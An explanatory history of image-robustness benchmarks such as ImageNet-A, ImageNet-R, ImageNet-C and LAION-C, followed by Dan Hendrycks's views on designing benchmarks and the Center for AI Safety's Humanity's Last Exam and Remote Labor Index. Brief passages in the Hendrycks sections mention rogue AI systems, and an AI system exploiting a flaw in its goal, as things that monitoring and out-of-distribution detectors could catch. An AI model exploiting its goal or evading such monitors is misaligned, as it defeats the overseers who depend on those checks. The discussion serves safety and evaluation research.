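The ImageNet-A comparison is a little unfair, since ResNet-101 resembles the networks used to filter that test. But nobody had filtered ImageNet-R that way, and CLIP still led by 51 points. Even a small CLIP model with only 63.4% accuracy on ImageNet, well below a ResNet-50, scored 31.4% on ImageNet-A and 69.2% on ImageNet-R, according to Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

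The earlier gains from data augmentation and network design were small by comparison. DeepAugment and AugMix together had added about 11 points to a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R, and the best design that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A had reached 28.2%. CLIP's own design did not explain its success either. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that OpenAI had found that neither the architecture nor the size of its CLIP models affected their robustness.

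CLIP also made progress on ImageNetV2, where Taori and colleagues had found that almost nothing helped. CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on it, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

On ImageNet-C, however, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were no more robust than comparable ImageNet models. *DINOv2* (2023) lists a mean Corruption Error (mCE) of 45.3% for a classifier built on a large open-source version of CLIP, which was trained on about two billion images. A ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix had already reached 44.5% using only ImageNet's images. The training procedures differed, so the small gap means little, but augmentation remained competitive on the kind of corruption it was designed for.

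### Looking for the cause

OpenAI suspected that classifiers trained on ImageNet can exploit quirks of the dataset that don't hold elsewhere, and that zero-shot CLIP hasn't had the chance to learn these quirks. To test this, OpenAI fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven robustness datasets did not improve.

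The experiment shows that training a model on ImageNet doesn't help it much on other tests, but it doesn't explain why CLIP did so well on them. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the wording of the category descriptions, and the training objective.

To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and category labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training pictures. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the captions, as CLIP does, and another on the labels. Both were about as robust as their accuracy on ordinary pictures predicted, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network improved accuracy but not effective robustness,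 which is robustness beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures predicts.

The caption-trained network was also a zero-shot classifier, so zero-shot classification alone doesn't make a model robust. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that training a robust CLIP model further on ImageNet reduces its robustness but doesn't eliminate it. Training on ImageNet therefore does some harm, as OpenAI suspected, but this explains only part of CLIP's advantage.

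In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the web pictures but removed most of the language. They started with a network that had learned from 14.8 million Flickr pictures without captions, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million pictures whose titles or descriptions named exactly one category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same pictures with all their captions was hardly more robust, scoring 37.9% and 19.9%.

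The other possible explanations did not account for CLIP's effective robustness either. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images wasn't the cause. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of wording the category descriptions, and any gain in effective robustness was no larger than they could get by mixing in random guesses. Training on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's produced little or no effective robustness.

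They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use a huge variety of images without paying people to label them. This fits the earlier finding that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from the ImageNet project, barely reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R.

The evidence is weaker for very accurate models. The best network trained on the original Flickr captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 3.0% on ImageNet-A. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the models in these experiments had low accuracy and calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Fang and colleagues credited the diversity of the web pictures, but their experiments mainly show that the choice of pictures matters. They don't show whether diversity helps in general or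 whether the web contains many pictures like those in the tests.

### Pictures that resemble the test

Hendrycks and colleagues had already cautioned in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that the Instagram pictures used to train a ResNeXt-101 might have included renditions. The model had an error of only 24.2% on ImageNet-R, but if it had trained on renditions, that score is weak evidence of how it would handle a style absent from its training data.

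OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own analysis of how much that data overlaps with the tests, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out. Researchers have instead studied versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar picture in the training data. This doesn't prove that the duplicates caused the difference, because drawings that are common on the web may also be easier to recognize.

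They therefore took about 200 million LAION pictures, already cleared of duplicates, removed those too similar to the test pictures, added ImageNet's training set, and trained new models. For example, if the ImageNet training picture closest to a test sketch of a dog had a similarity score of 0.6, they would delete every LAION picture that scored above 0.6 for that sketch. They did the same for the rest of the test set. This made the test as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web pictures as to one trained on ImageNet.

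| Web pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23.3% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Similar to ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.0% | 72.4% | 50.3% |
| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 23.4% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 22.2% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch fell, but not by much. When only the pictures similar to ImageNet-Sketch were removed from the training data, a model still got 44.8% of the sketches right, compared with about 14% for a typical ImageNet-trained model of the same ordinary accuracy. Similar training pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

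But this procedure could remove sketches of dogs while leaving sketches of cats. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole style. They labeled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then used most of them to train programs to sort the rest of LAION.

At least 7.9% of the 200 million web pictures, or about 16 million, were renditions, and a less strict count gave 13.9%. For ImageNet's training set, the figures were 0.4% and 1.2%. After the 2023 study removed pictures similar to those in the tests, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were still renditions.

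Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that their program had classified as natural. This model did significantly worse on renditions than models trained on the usual mixture, and the researchers concluded that much of CLIP's success with renditions depends on having renditions in its training data.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognize a cartoon dog without having seen a similar one, but it does much better if it has seen cartoons of other things. Combining a familiar object with a familiar style takes more than memorization, but it is easier than ImageNet-R's original task of recognizing renditions after learning almost entirely from photographs. So the caution about Instagram was justified, at least for this other collection of web pictures.

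ImageNet-A is harder to explain this way. Removing the web pictures that most resembled it lowered the score by only 0.3 points, and its photographs share no style that a program could find and delete. The choice of training data does seem to matter, since OpenAI's small CLIP scored 31.4% on ImageNet-A and a LAION-trained model scored 21.6%, although their ImageNet accuracies differed by less than half a point. Nobody has identified which pictures made the difference.

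### Scores and use since 2023

Developers of new vision models still report results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a Meta model with 7 billion parameters that learns from pictures without captions or labels, and compares it with other leading models. For each model, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features using ImageNet. They chose the settings using ordinary ImageNet pictures, then ran the classifier on the other tests. The table adds the original ResNet-50 results for comparison.

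| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.2% | 36.1% | 76.7% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 56.5% | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 74.5% | 82.3% | 29.5% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 81.6% | 85.2% | 33.0% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 24.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 30.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 22.7% |
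| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 19.6% |

Google's ViT-22B, which learned from billions of labeled pictures, scored 94.3% on ImageNet-R and 83.8% on ImageNet-A under a slightly different procedure.

The best models have little room left to improve on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. PEcore's 89.0% on ImageNet-A is close to the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. On ImageNet-R, SigLIP 2 and PEcore have the same score, and DINOv3 is about a point behind.

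ImageNet-C isn't saturated, because it still separates models. SigLIP 2 and PEcore are almost tied on ordinary ImageNet, but their mCEs are 30.0% and 22.7%. ImageNet-A can also still separate models below the very top. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP have the same ImageNet accuracy, but EVA-CLIP is seven points better on ImageNet-A, while AIMv2 is better on ImageNet-C.

Models have nonetheless improved greatly on corrupted pictures. AlexNet mislabels about 79% of them on average, so DINOv3's mCE of 19.6% means it mislabels roughly 15%, compared with 11.6% of clean pictures. Corruption lowers DINOv3's accuracy by about 4 points, compared with about 37 for the original ResNet-50.

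Other researchers use the tests too, including in the RobustBench ranking. A software package by Claudio Michaelis and others applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to other pictures. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (November 2026) includes CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, among its 18 tests of large vision models. Model developers have used ImageNet-O less, and neither DINO paper lists it among its robustness tests.

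### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer measures what its designers intended, even if it still separates models. The web is full of blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a good score may only mean that a model has trained on images with similar flaws.

The LAION-C paper reports that pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corrupted images were easy to find in LAION. It also introduces a new test, LAION-C, and compares both tests with LAION using a standard measure of how much two collections differ in the features a network extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

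Li and colleagues also call ImageNet-C saturated, because the best models' scores level off on a version with only 16 broad categories. That version is much easier than the full test, where *DINOv3* found clear differences, so their argument about saturation is weaker than the one about familiarity.

LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet validation pictures from 16 broad categories such as "bird" and "boat". Li and colleagues set the strengths so that the mildest versions were easy to classify and, on the hardest, either people or an ordinary vision transformer could only guess.

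They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each person looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The table compares the best person on each distortion with the best of 16 vision models.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar color | 53.6% | 58.0% |
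| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture and its color channels sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short colored lines | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small pieces of other pictures | 53.4% | 35.7% |

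The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%, and the best people on each distortion averaged 55.2%. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Two general-purpose models that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the test. Both date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models of this kind.

Li and colleagues describe a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or beating the best people. That is true of the averages, but the models' lead comes almost entirely from three of the six distortions. Each person saw only two distortions, so about six people saw each one.

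On two of the three LAION-C distortions where models did much better, shapes or stickers cover between 62% and 93% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models often use the background that remains visible. Hendrycks and colleagues had made ImageNet-A to expose classifiers that identify objects by their surroundings, but relying on the surroundings can raise a model's score on LAION-C.

Models can score low on LAION-C even though its distorted pictures are still recognizable. When Li and colleagues trained one model on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%. They ask others not to train on the distortions except for analysis, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for ImageNet-C.

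Any image damage common enough to matter in everyday use is probably already on the web, so it is hard to make a test for web-trained models that is both realistic and new. A camera can easily blur a picture of a bird, but it will never replace the bird with a mosaic of other photographs. ImageNet-C is still the more natural choice for someone who wants to know whether a model can handle bad pictures, regardless of why it can.

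Despite their differences, ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models fairly similarly. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two tests was 0.66. Ignoring ties, they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

### Failures that remain

A model can do well on a robustness test because it copes better with unfamiliar pictures, or because its training data now include pictures like those in the test. Both help when the model is used on such pictures, but training on similar pictures offers less protection against unanticipated changes.

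In an early example from OpenAI, CLIP could read text in many pictures but recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. People recognize 99.75%, and small networks trained on MNIST had been reading the digits almost perfectly for years. OpenAI cited the result as evidence that CLIP generalizes poorly to pictures that its training data don't cover.

Even mild shifts still lower accuracy. In the *DINOv3* comparison, every model scored between 6 and 10 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, including those with more than 90% accuracy on ImageNet-R. DINOv3 itself fell from 88.4% to 81.4%. Some of this loss may come from how the original ImageNetV2 pictures were selected, and some from fitting the final classifier to ImageNet.

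In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine types of common image edits, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They measured how much each edit changed a model's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a picture, and found the models "generally non-robust". The edits also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used the embeddings.

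These results are compatible with DINOv3's low error on ImageNet-C, which includes the same three edits, because an embedding can change considerably without changing the predicted category. A dog classifier might give a compressed photograph the same label as the original even if a search program fails to match the two. A model's ImageNet-C score may therefore not show how well it will work for other purposes. Liu and colleagues found that their own measures could predict how much performance would fall, and that further training could make the embeddings more stable without making them less useful.

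## 2021 to 2024: the lessons Hendrycks drew about benchmarks

By 2021, Hendrycks had spent five years measuring how models fail on unfamiliar data, and he began to place that work in a wider research plan. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed open problems in machine learning safety, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had done five years earlier. They sorted the problems into four groups: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (giving systems the right goals) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks).

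### A call for harsher tests

Hendrycks and colleagues put distribution shift under robustness. They cited ImageNet-C and *The Many Faces of Robustness* as existing tests, then asked for much harsher ones. Their main example was the stop sign, which may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an electronic display. A driver should ignore one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but a single mistake can cause a crash. They wanted benchmarks to include events that are hard even for people and to find the point at which a system breaks. They preferred "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones.

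An average like ImageNet-C's score suits this goal poorly. A car that meets 10,000 stop signs and misreads only the ten unusual ones is still 99.9% accurate. ImageNet-A comes closer because it consists entirely of images that a classifier got wrong, but Hendrycks and colleagues cited the ImageNet-A paper in their discussion of attackers. They suggested that preparing a system for an attacker's worst case might also prepare it for unusual events. The earlier results gave this idea little support, since ordinary adversarial training had made a ResNet-50 slightly worse on ImageNet-A and much worse on ImageNet-C.

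The preference for wild shifts fits what Hendrycks had argued in his dispute with Taori and colleagues, that ImageNetV2, a mild shift, left little accuracy to recover, though this connection is an inference. For the distinction between mild and wild shifts, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a book on financial markets by Benoit Mandelbrot and Richard Hudson.

They also wanted tests that go beyond classification, because a set of separate photographs can't test for two kinds of problem. A digital assistant might know how to book a flight with a credit card but choose the wrong destination, which they called a competent error. Other systems change the conditions they later face, as automated traders did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when they erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

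Hendrycks and colleagues classed out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a monitoring problem. They cited the 2016 softmax paper alongside Bendale and Boult's work on open set recognition, which the 2016 paper had left out. They wanted detectors to warn the people who run a dangerous system and to catch malicious users, who have good reason to try new tactics.

Such a detector must rarely raise false alarms, or its operators will learn to ignore it. If one input in 10,000 is hazardous, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs raises about 500 false alarms for every hazard. Researchers commonly compare detectors at that 5% rate, so a detector with an excellent published score could still be useless for this job. In 2021, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, detectors for large images still couldn't reliably flag random noise of a kind they had not seen before.

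### The case for supplying metrics

Hendrycks later explained that he and his co-authors had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). In 2022, he and Thomas Woodside discussed this risk openly in a series of online posts about an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety.

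Hendrycks and Woodside gave OOD detection a much larger purpose in these posts. They hoped it would lead to a "watchdog" that could spot rogue AI systems early, and to detectors that scan hospitals for new pathogens. They also listed objections, including that a warning about a rogue system is no help if it comes too late for anyone to stop the system.

The 2022 list no longer included robustness to natural shifts, and its only entry under robustness was resistance to attackers. Hendrycks and Woodside said the list was incomplete and did not explain this omission, but it may follow from their rule of choosing problems that researchers could work on without making AI more capable in general. By their account, general progress barely helps against attackers. It had helped greatly with natural shifts, as CLIP's results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R had shown the year before.

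Hendrycks and Woodside argued that the first step in getting machine learning researchers to work on a new problem is to define a good metric for it. Once somebody has turned a vague goal into a number, many groups can try to improve it, compare very different methods and build on one another's small gains. Scores that depend on human judges are slower and more expensive to collect, and they are noisier. Hendrycks and Woodside cited earlier remarks to the same effect by the computer scientists David Patterson and David McAllester.

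They also argued that a new technique occasionally replaces most earlier methods, as AlexNet did in computer vision and BERT did in language processing. Someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still be useful in 2022, but could have built a dataset or trained researchers, and both might have remained useful.

The history of the vision benchmarks partly supports this. ImageNet outlasted the methods that came before AlexNet, and ImageNet-C still separated the best vision models in 2025, long after the networks it was built to test were out of date. But the maximum softmax probability, a method from 2016, also remained in use after large language models arrived, while Hendrycks dropped the Icons-50 dataset within a year. He told The Cognitive Revolution that before MMLU, his multi-subject knowledge test, he saw new language benchmarks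 "dying" every few months. People remember ImageNet because it lasted, which makes datasets in general seem more durable than they are.

A dataset can also stay in use while what it measures changes, as happened with ImageNet-C once models began to train on blurry and compressed pictures from the web.

### The Center's advice on building benchmarks

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, and Woodside was its first employee. That year they drafted *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center's short guide to building benchmarks. The Center's *AI Risks* page lists the guide's publication date as October 29, 2024, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) cites a copy retrieved twelve days later. Hendrycks and Woodside may have revised the guide before publication. But it refers to "our last post" on the limits of human feedback, a subject of the 2022 series, so much of the advice probably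 predates the Center's own benchmarks.

The guide opens with the same claim about metrics and then explains why most benchmarks fail. A benchmark has to be easy to use, cheap to run, hard to game and relevant to a real problem, and researchers must be able to make progress on it. One serious weakness can outweigh all of a benchmark's strengths. Researchers also favor benchmarks that others already use, so a few tests get most of the attention.

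### Size and scoring

The Center for AI Safety recommends tests large enough to reveal an improvement of one percentage point, which usually means at least a few thousand examples. Hendrycks criticized GPQA, a science test with about 500 questions, because its scores have a margin of error of about five points.

Whether a few thousand examples are enough depends on how often two models disagree. If both take the same test, only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between them. When the models are close, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about

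$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where n is the number of examples and d is the share on which exactly one model is right. If d is 10%, the margin shrinks to one point at about 3,800 examples. If d is 30%, it takes about 11,500.

ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures, ImageNet-R has 30,000 and ImageNet-C starts from 50,000 photographs, so all three are large enough for many comparisons. Real Blurry Images, with 1,000 photographs, is too small for those comparisons. Even if two models disagreed on only 10% of the photographs, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy would be about two percentage points.

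The Center also advises researchers to choose a metric that their field already uses, with a clear floor and ceiling, and to report how well people and random guessing do. ImageNet-A fits this advice well. Its score is plain accuracy, and Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated how well their graduate students would do.

ImageNet-C does much worse by this standard. Its metric, mean Corruption Error (mCE), was new and compares a classifier's error rates with AlexNet's. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 129%, based on AlexNet's published error rates. The 2019 paper gave no human score. Researchers adopted the benchmark anyway, so an unfamiliar metric evidently doesn't prevent adoption.

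### One number or several

The Center writes that "some researchers instinctively resist averaging performance across the subcategories" and calls this a very bad idea. It argues that researchers are more likely to use a benchmark with one headline number, because nobody can remember a dozen slightly different ones.

ImageNet-C follows this advice closely. It reduces results on 75 combinations of corruption and severity to one number, the mean corruption error (mCE). But Hendrycks and his co-authors had concluded in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that robustness is not a single quantity.

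The two positions are compatible if each test has one score and researchers use several tests, as the 2020 paper recommended. But an average can hide an important weakness even within one test. The noise-trained network of Yin and colleagues did better on average but much worse in fog, and somebody choosing a classifier for a harbor camera would need the fog result.

The objection is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* points out that a model that succeeds at 5% of a set of hacking tasks may or may not be dangerous, depending on which attack the evaluator is worried about. The paper recommends scoring partial progress and reporting several measures. A single number is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release, even though it works well for a competition between researchers.

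### Low starting scores

The guide warns that if models already score 90%, researchers will assume there is little left to do. It advises benchmark designers to concentrate on what is hardest for current systems and "remove parts of the benchmark that are already solved".

This rule nearly describes how Hendrycks and his co-authors built ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. Several of the 2016 tests would break it, because the softmax score already had an AUROC of 95% or more, which left later methods little room to improve.

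The guide does not discuss the bias against the filter model that Phang and colleagues measured in 2021. A designer who removes every item that one current model gets right may end up with a test that is especially hard for that model. Very low scores also make weak models hard to compare, as with the ordinary networks that scored about 2% on ImageNet-A.

### Many sources of variation

Designers often overestimate the variety of data that a program generates. The Center argues that adding a random number generator to one procedure adds a single dimension of variation, however many examples it produces. Material from the internet is usually more varied because many people made it in different ways. In the guide's example, mathematics problems written by people have more kinds of structure than those generated by an algorithm.

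By this standard, ImageNet-C is not very varied for a set of 3.75 million pictures, because they come from 15 procedures at five strengths. It is still much better than a test with one kind of noise. ImageNet-R is more varied in style, since its paintings, toys and tattoos come from many makers.

Mintun and colleagues' research supports the rule, since a test with few kinds of change makes it easier for a method to succeed just because its training edits resemble the test. The guide doesn't cite this research, so there is no direct evidence that the research prompted the rule.

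### Other rules, and the exception of 2016

Three more rules separate the early papers:

| Rule | Early work that fits | Early work that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid combining many kinds of data | The ImageNet test sets contain only pictures | The 2016 paper covers images, text and speech |
| Keep the test the same over time | ImageNet-C comes as finished picture files | The 2016 paper let researchers choose their own datasets |
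| Publish a simple baseline and a better method | The 2016 paper has the softmax score and the abnormality module | Almost nothing helped on ImageNet-O |

Hendrycks and Gimpel deliberately broke two of these rules in the 2016 paper because they wanted detectors tested on several kinds of data and left the choice of datasets to others. This made the baseline easy to adopt but the results hard to compare. Years later, other researchers built OpenOOD to provide the common tests the field lacked. That history is a good argument for keeping a test the same, although Hendrycks had recommended the opposite in his early paper.

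The Center's third rule is that designers should show that progress is possible, and try out their own benchmark in the process. The same paper fits this rule especially well, because Hendrycks and Gimpel built the abnormality module for much the same reason.

The guide also recommends that designers stay involved after publication. Researchers can always find a method that exploits some quirk of a test, and reviewers may not notice, so designers should do good research on the problem themselves. Hendrycks did this for ImageNet-C with AugMix and DeepAugment. According to the guide, solving a benchmark doesn't mean solving the underlying problem, and new benchmarks then have to expose what the old one missed.

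### What Hendrycks has said about the influence

The most direct link between the early papers and the advice is the author note at the end of *Devising ML Metrics*. It credits Hendrycks with "the main baseline for OOD detection", ImageNet-C, MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The note presents these as his credentials and does not link particular lessons to particular projects. The guide's example of a successful benchmark is ImageNet. The Center writes that its many categories made it harder to game, although nobody recognized this until about a decade later.

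Hendrycks and Woodside came close to a general account in 2022, when they wrote that some of the people behind Pragmatic AI Safety had been developing the approach in academia for several years. That description would cover the vision research, but also MMLU and MATH, which already existed by then.

In his 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Hendrycks credited computer vision with shaping his attitude to research. He had trained mostly on vision papers, and he summed up the philosophy he learned as "You look at the number". That culture was well established in the ImageNet competition before he published anything.

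When the interviewer brought up ImageNet-C, Hendrycks talked about whether larger models become more robust. He said vision robustness had improved by perhaps one or two percent a year on a "toy" task and had looked almost hopeless. He was probably thinking of deliberate attacks, because progress on ImageNet-C was faster, with researchers cutting a ResNet-50's mCE by 23 points in about two years. If so, the lesson he remembered best from vision was how hard it is to make models robust to such attacks.

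The advice to start with low scores, look for data online and include many sources of variation could have come from Hendrycks's work on MMLU as easily as from ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. By his account, language benchmarks kept becoming obsolete because their designers searched for gaps in models' grasp of English, which models soon closed. He had been writing a test of ethical understanding, found that models were starting to do well on it, and turned to legal questions because they were harder. He then added almost any exam that people take, copying questions from the internet for about a month, and ended up with 57 subjects.

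In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk from around the beginning of 2023, Hendrycks said that OOD detection was the first safety problem he had worked on. He was still happy with the choice because detection has so many uses, from catching intruders to noticing when an AI system exploits a flaw in its goal. He also said that random snow, one of ImageNet-C's corruptions, often fails to fool a classifier, but an attacker can search for a pattern of snow that does. He recommended testing models against many such attacks not seen in training, which extends the idea of unfamiliar corruptions from the average case to the worst case.

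## 2022 to 2026: what the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks kept and changed

The Center for AI Safety's guide recommends that a new benchmark start with low scores. Two of the center's best-known benchmarks, both made with the data company Scale AI, did. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organizers screened out questions that language models could answer, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors had screened out photographs for ImageNet-A. For the Remote Labor Index, the center and Scale AI chose a kind of work that AI systems still did badly.

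### Questions written to stump models

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed. One question requires translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another requires knowing how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from contributors who competed for a $500,000 prize fund. They first tested each question on several leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that passed. Experts then reviewed these in two rounds to choose the final set.

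Hendrycks and colleagues filtered existing photographs to make ImageNet-A, whereas the exam's contributors could keep writing new questions until the models failed. Phan and colleagues also screened questions with models from several companies, which Phang and colleagues had suggested might reduce the bias against any one filter model. That probably helps, but the exam is still a poor way to compare the screening models with other models.

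Unlike the downloadable ResNet-50, which scores zero on ImageNet-A, the screening models scored above zero on the finished exam. A language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so some models later correctly answered questions they had failed during screening. Phan and colleagues kept those questions and chose not to filter "strongly adversarially". Removing them would have lowered the scores partly by excluding lucky guesses.

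### Wrong answers that pass the filter

A model also fails a question when the official answer is wrong, so the filter selects for faulty questions as well as hard ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and never match a wrong official answer, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 21%.

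The reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, but they didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. This check was much weaker than ImageNet-A's, where a trained student could see at a glance whether a photograph showed a dragonfly. Li and colleagues removed only 1.7% of ImageNet-A's pictures.

FutureHouse, a builder of AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it.

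Phan and colleagues then ran their own checks, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set and about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Counting every question that even one reviewer disputed raised the second figure to 25%, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many experts had to object. Expert disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but if 15% of the official answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score only about 85%.

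In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revisions addressed ambiguous wording and other flaws as well as wrong answers. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the test.

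Zhai and colleagues also used models to help find errors. Experts made the final decisions, but a check that starts from disagreements between models and the answer key is more likely to find mistakes that lowered the models' scores than mistakes that raised them. Some of the rise in scores may come from this imbalance.

After the exam's release, Scale AI offered rewards for finding serious errors in it. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep revising. The Center for AI Safety guide advises against frequent updates because they make scores hard to compare over time, but a fixed test would have left known errors in place. Keeping numbered versions and retesting old models on each new one would avoid most of this conflict.

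### Freelance projects and human judges

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural designs, video games and data analyses. They bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers, along with the client's instructions, the necessary files and the finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

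The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human judges find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best of six agents, scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. Common failures included corrupted files, missing parts and truncated videos, such as one that ran eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The test, which agents almost completely failed at launch, could therefore separate the leading models about a year later.

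Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed physical work, teamwork or contact with the client, but their published rules did not filter out projects that a model could do. The projects also took as long on average as a random sample of jobs on the freelance site Upwork. The 2.5% is therefore a rough estimate of how often agents could do this kind of work, whereas a classifier's 2% score on ImageNet-A gives almost no idea of how often it fails on ordinary photographs.

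With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points. Hendrycks had criticized GPQA for a slightly smaller margin. The projects are so expensive to collect and grade that a much larger test may not have been practical. The gap between 21% and 41% is too large to be due to chance, but the test can't reliably detect a one-point improvement.

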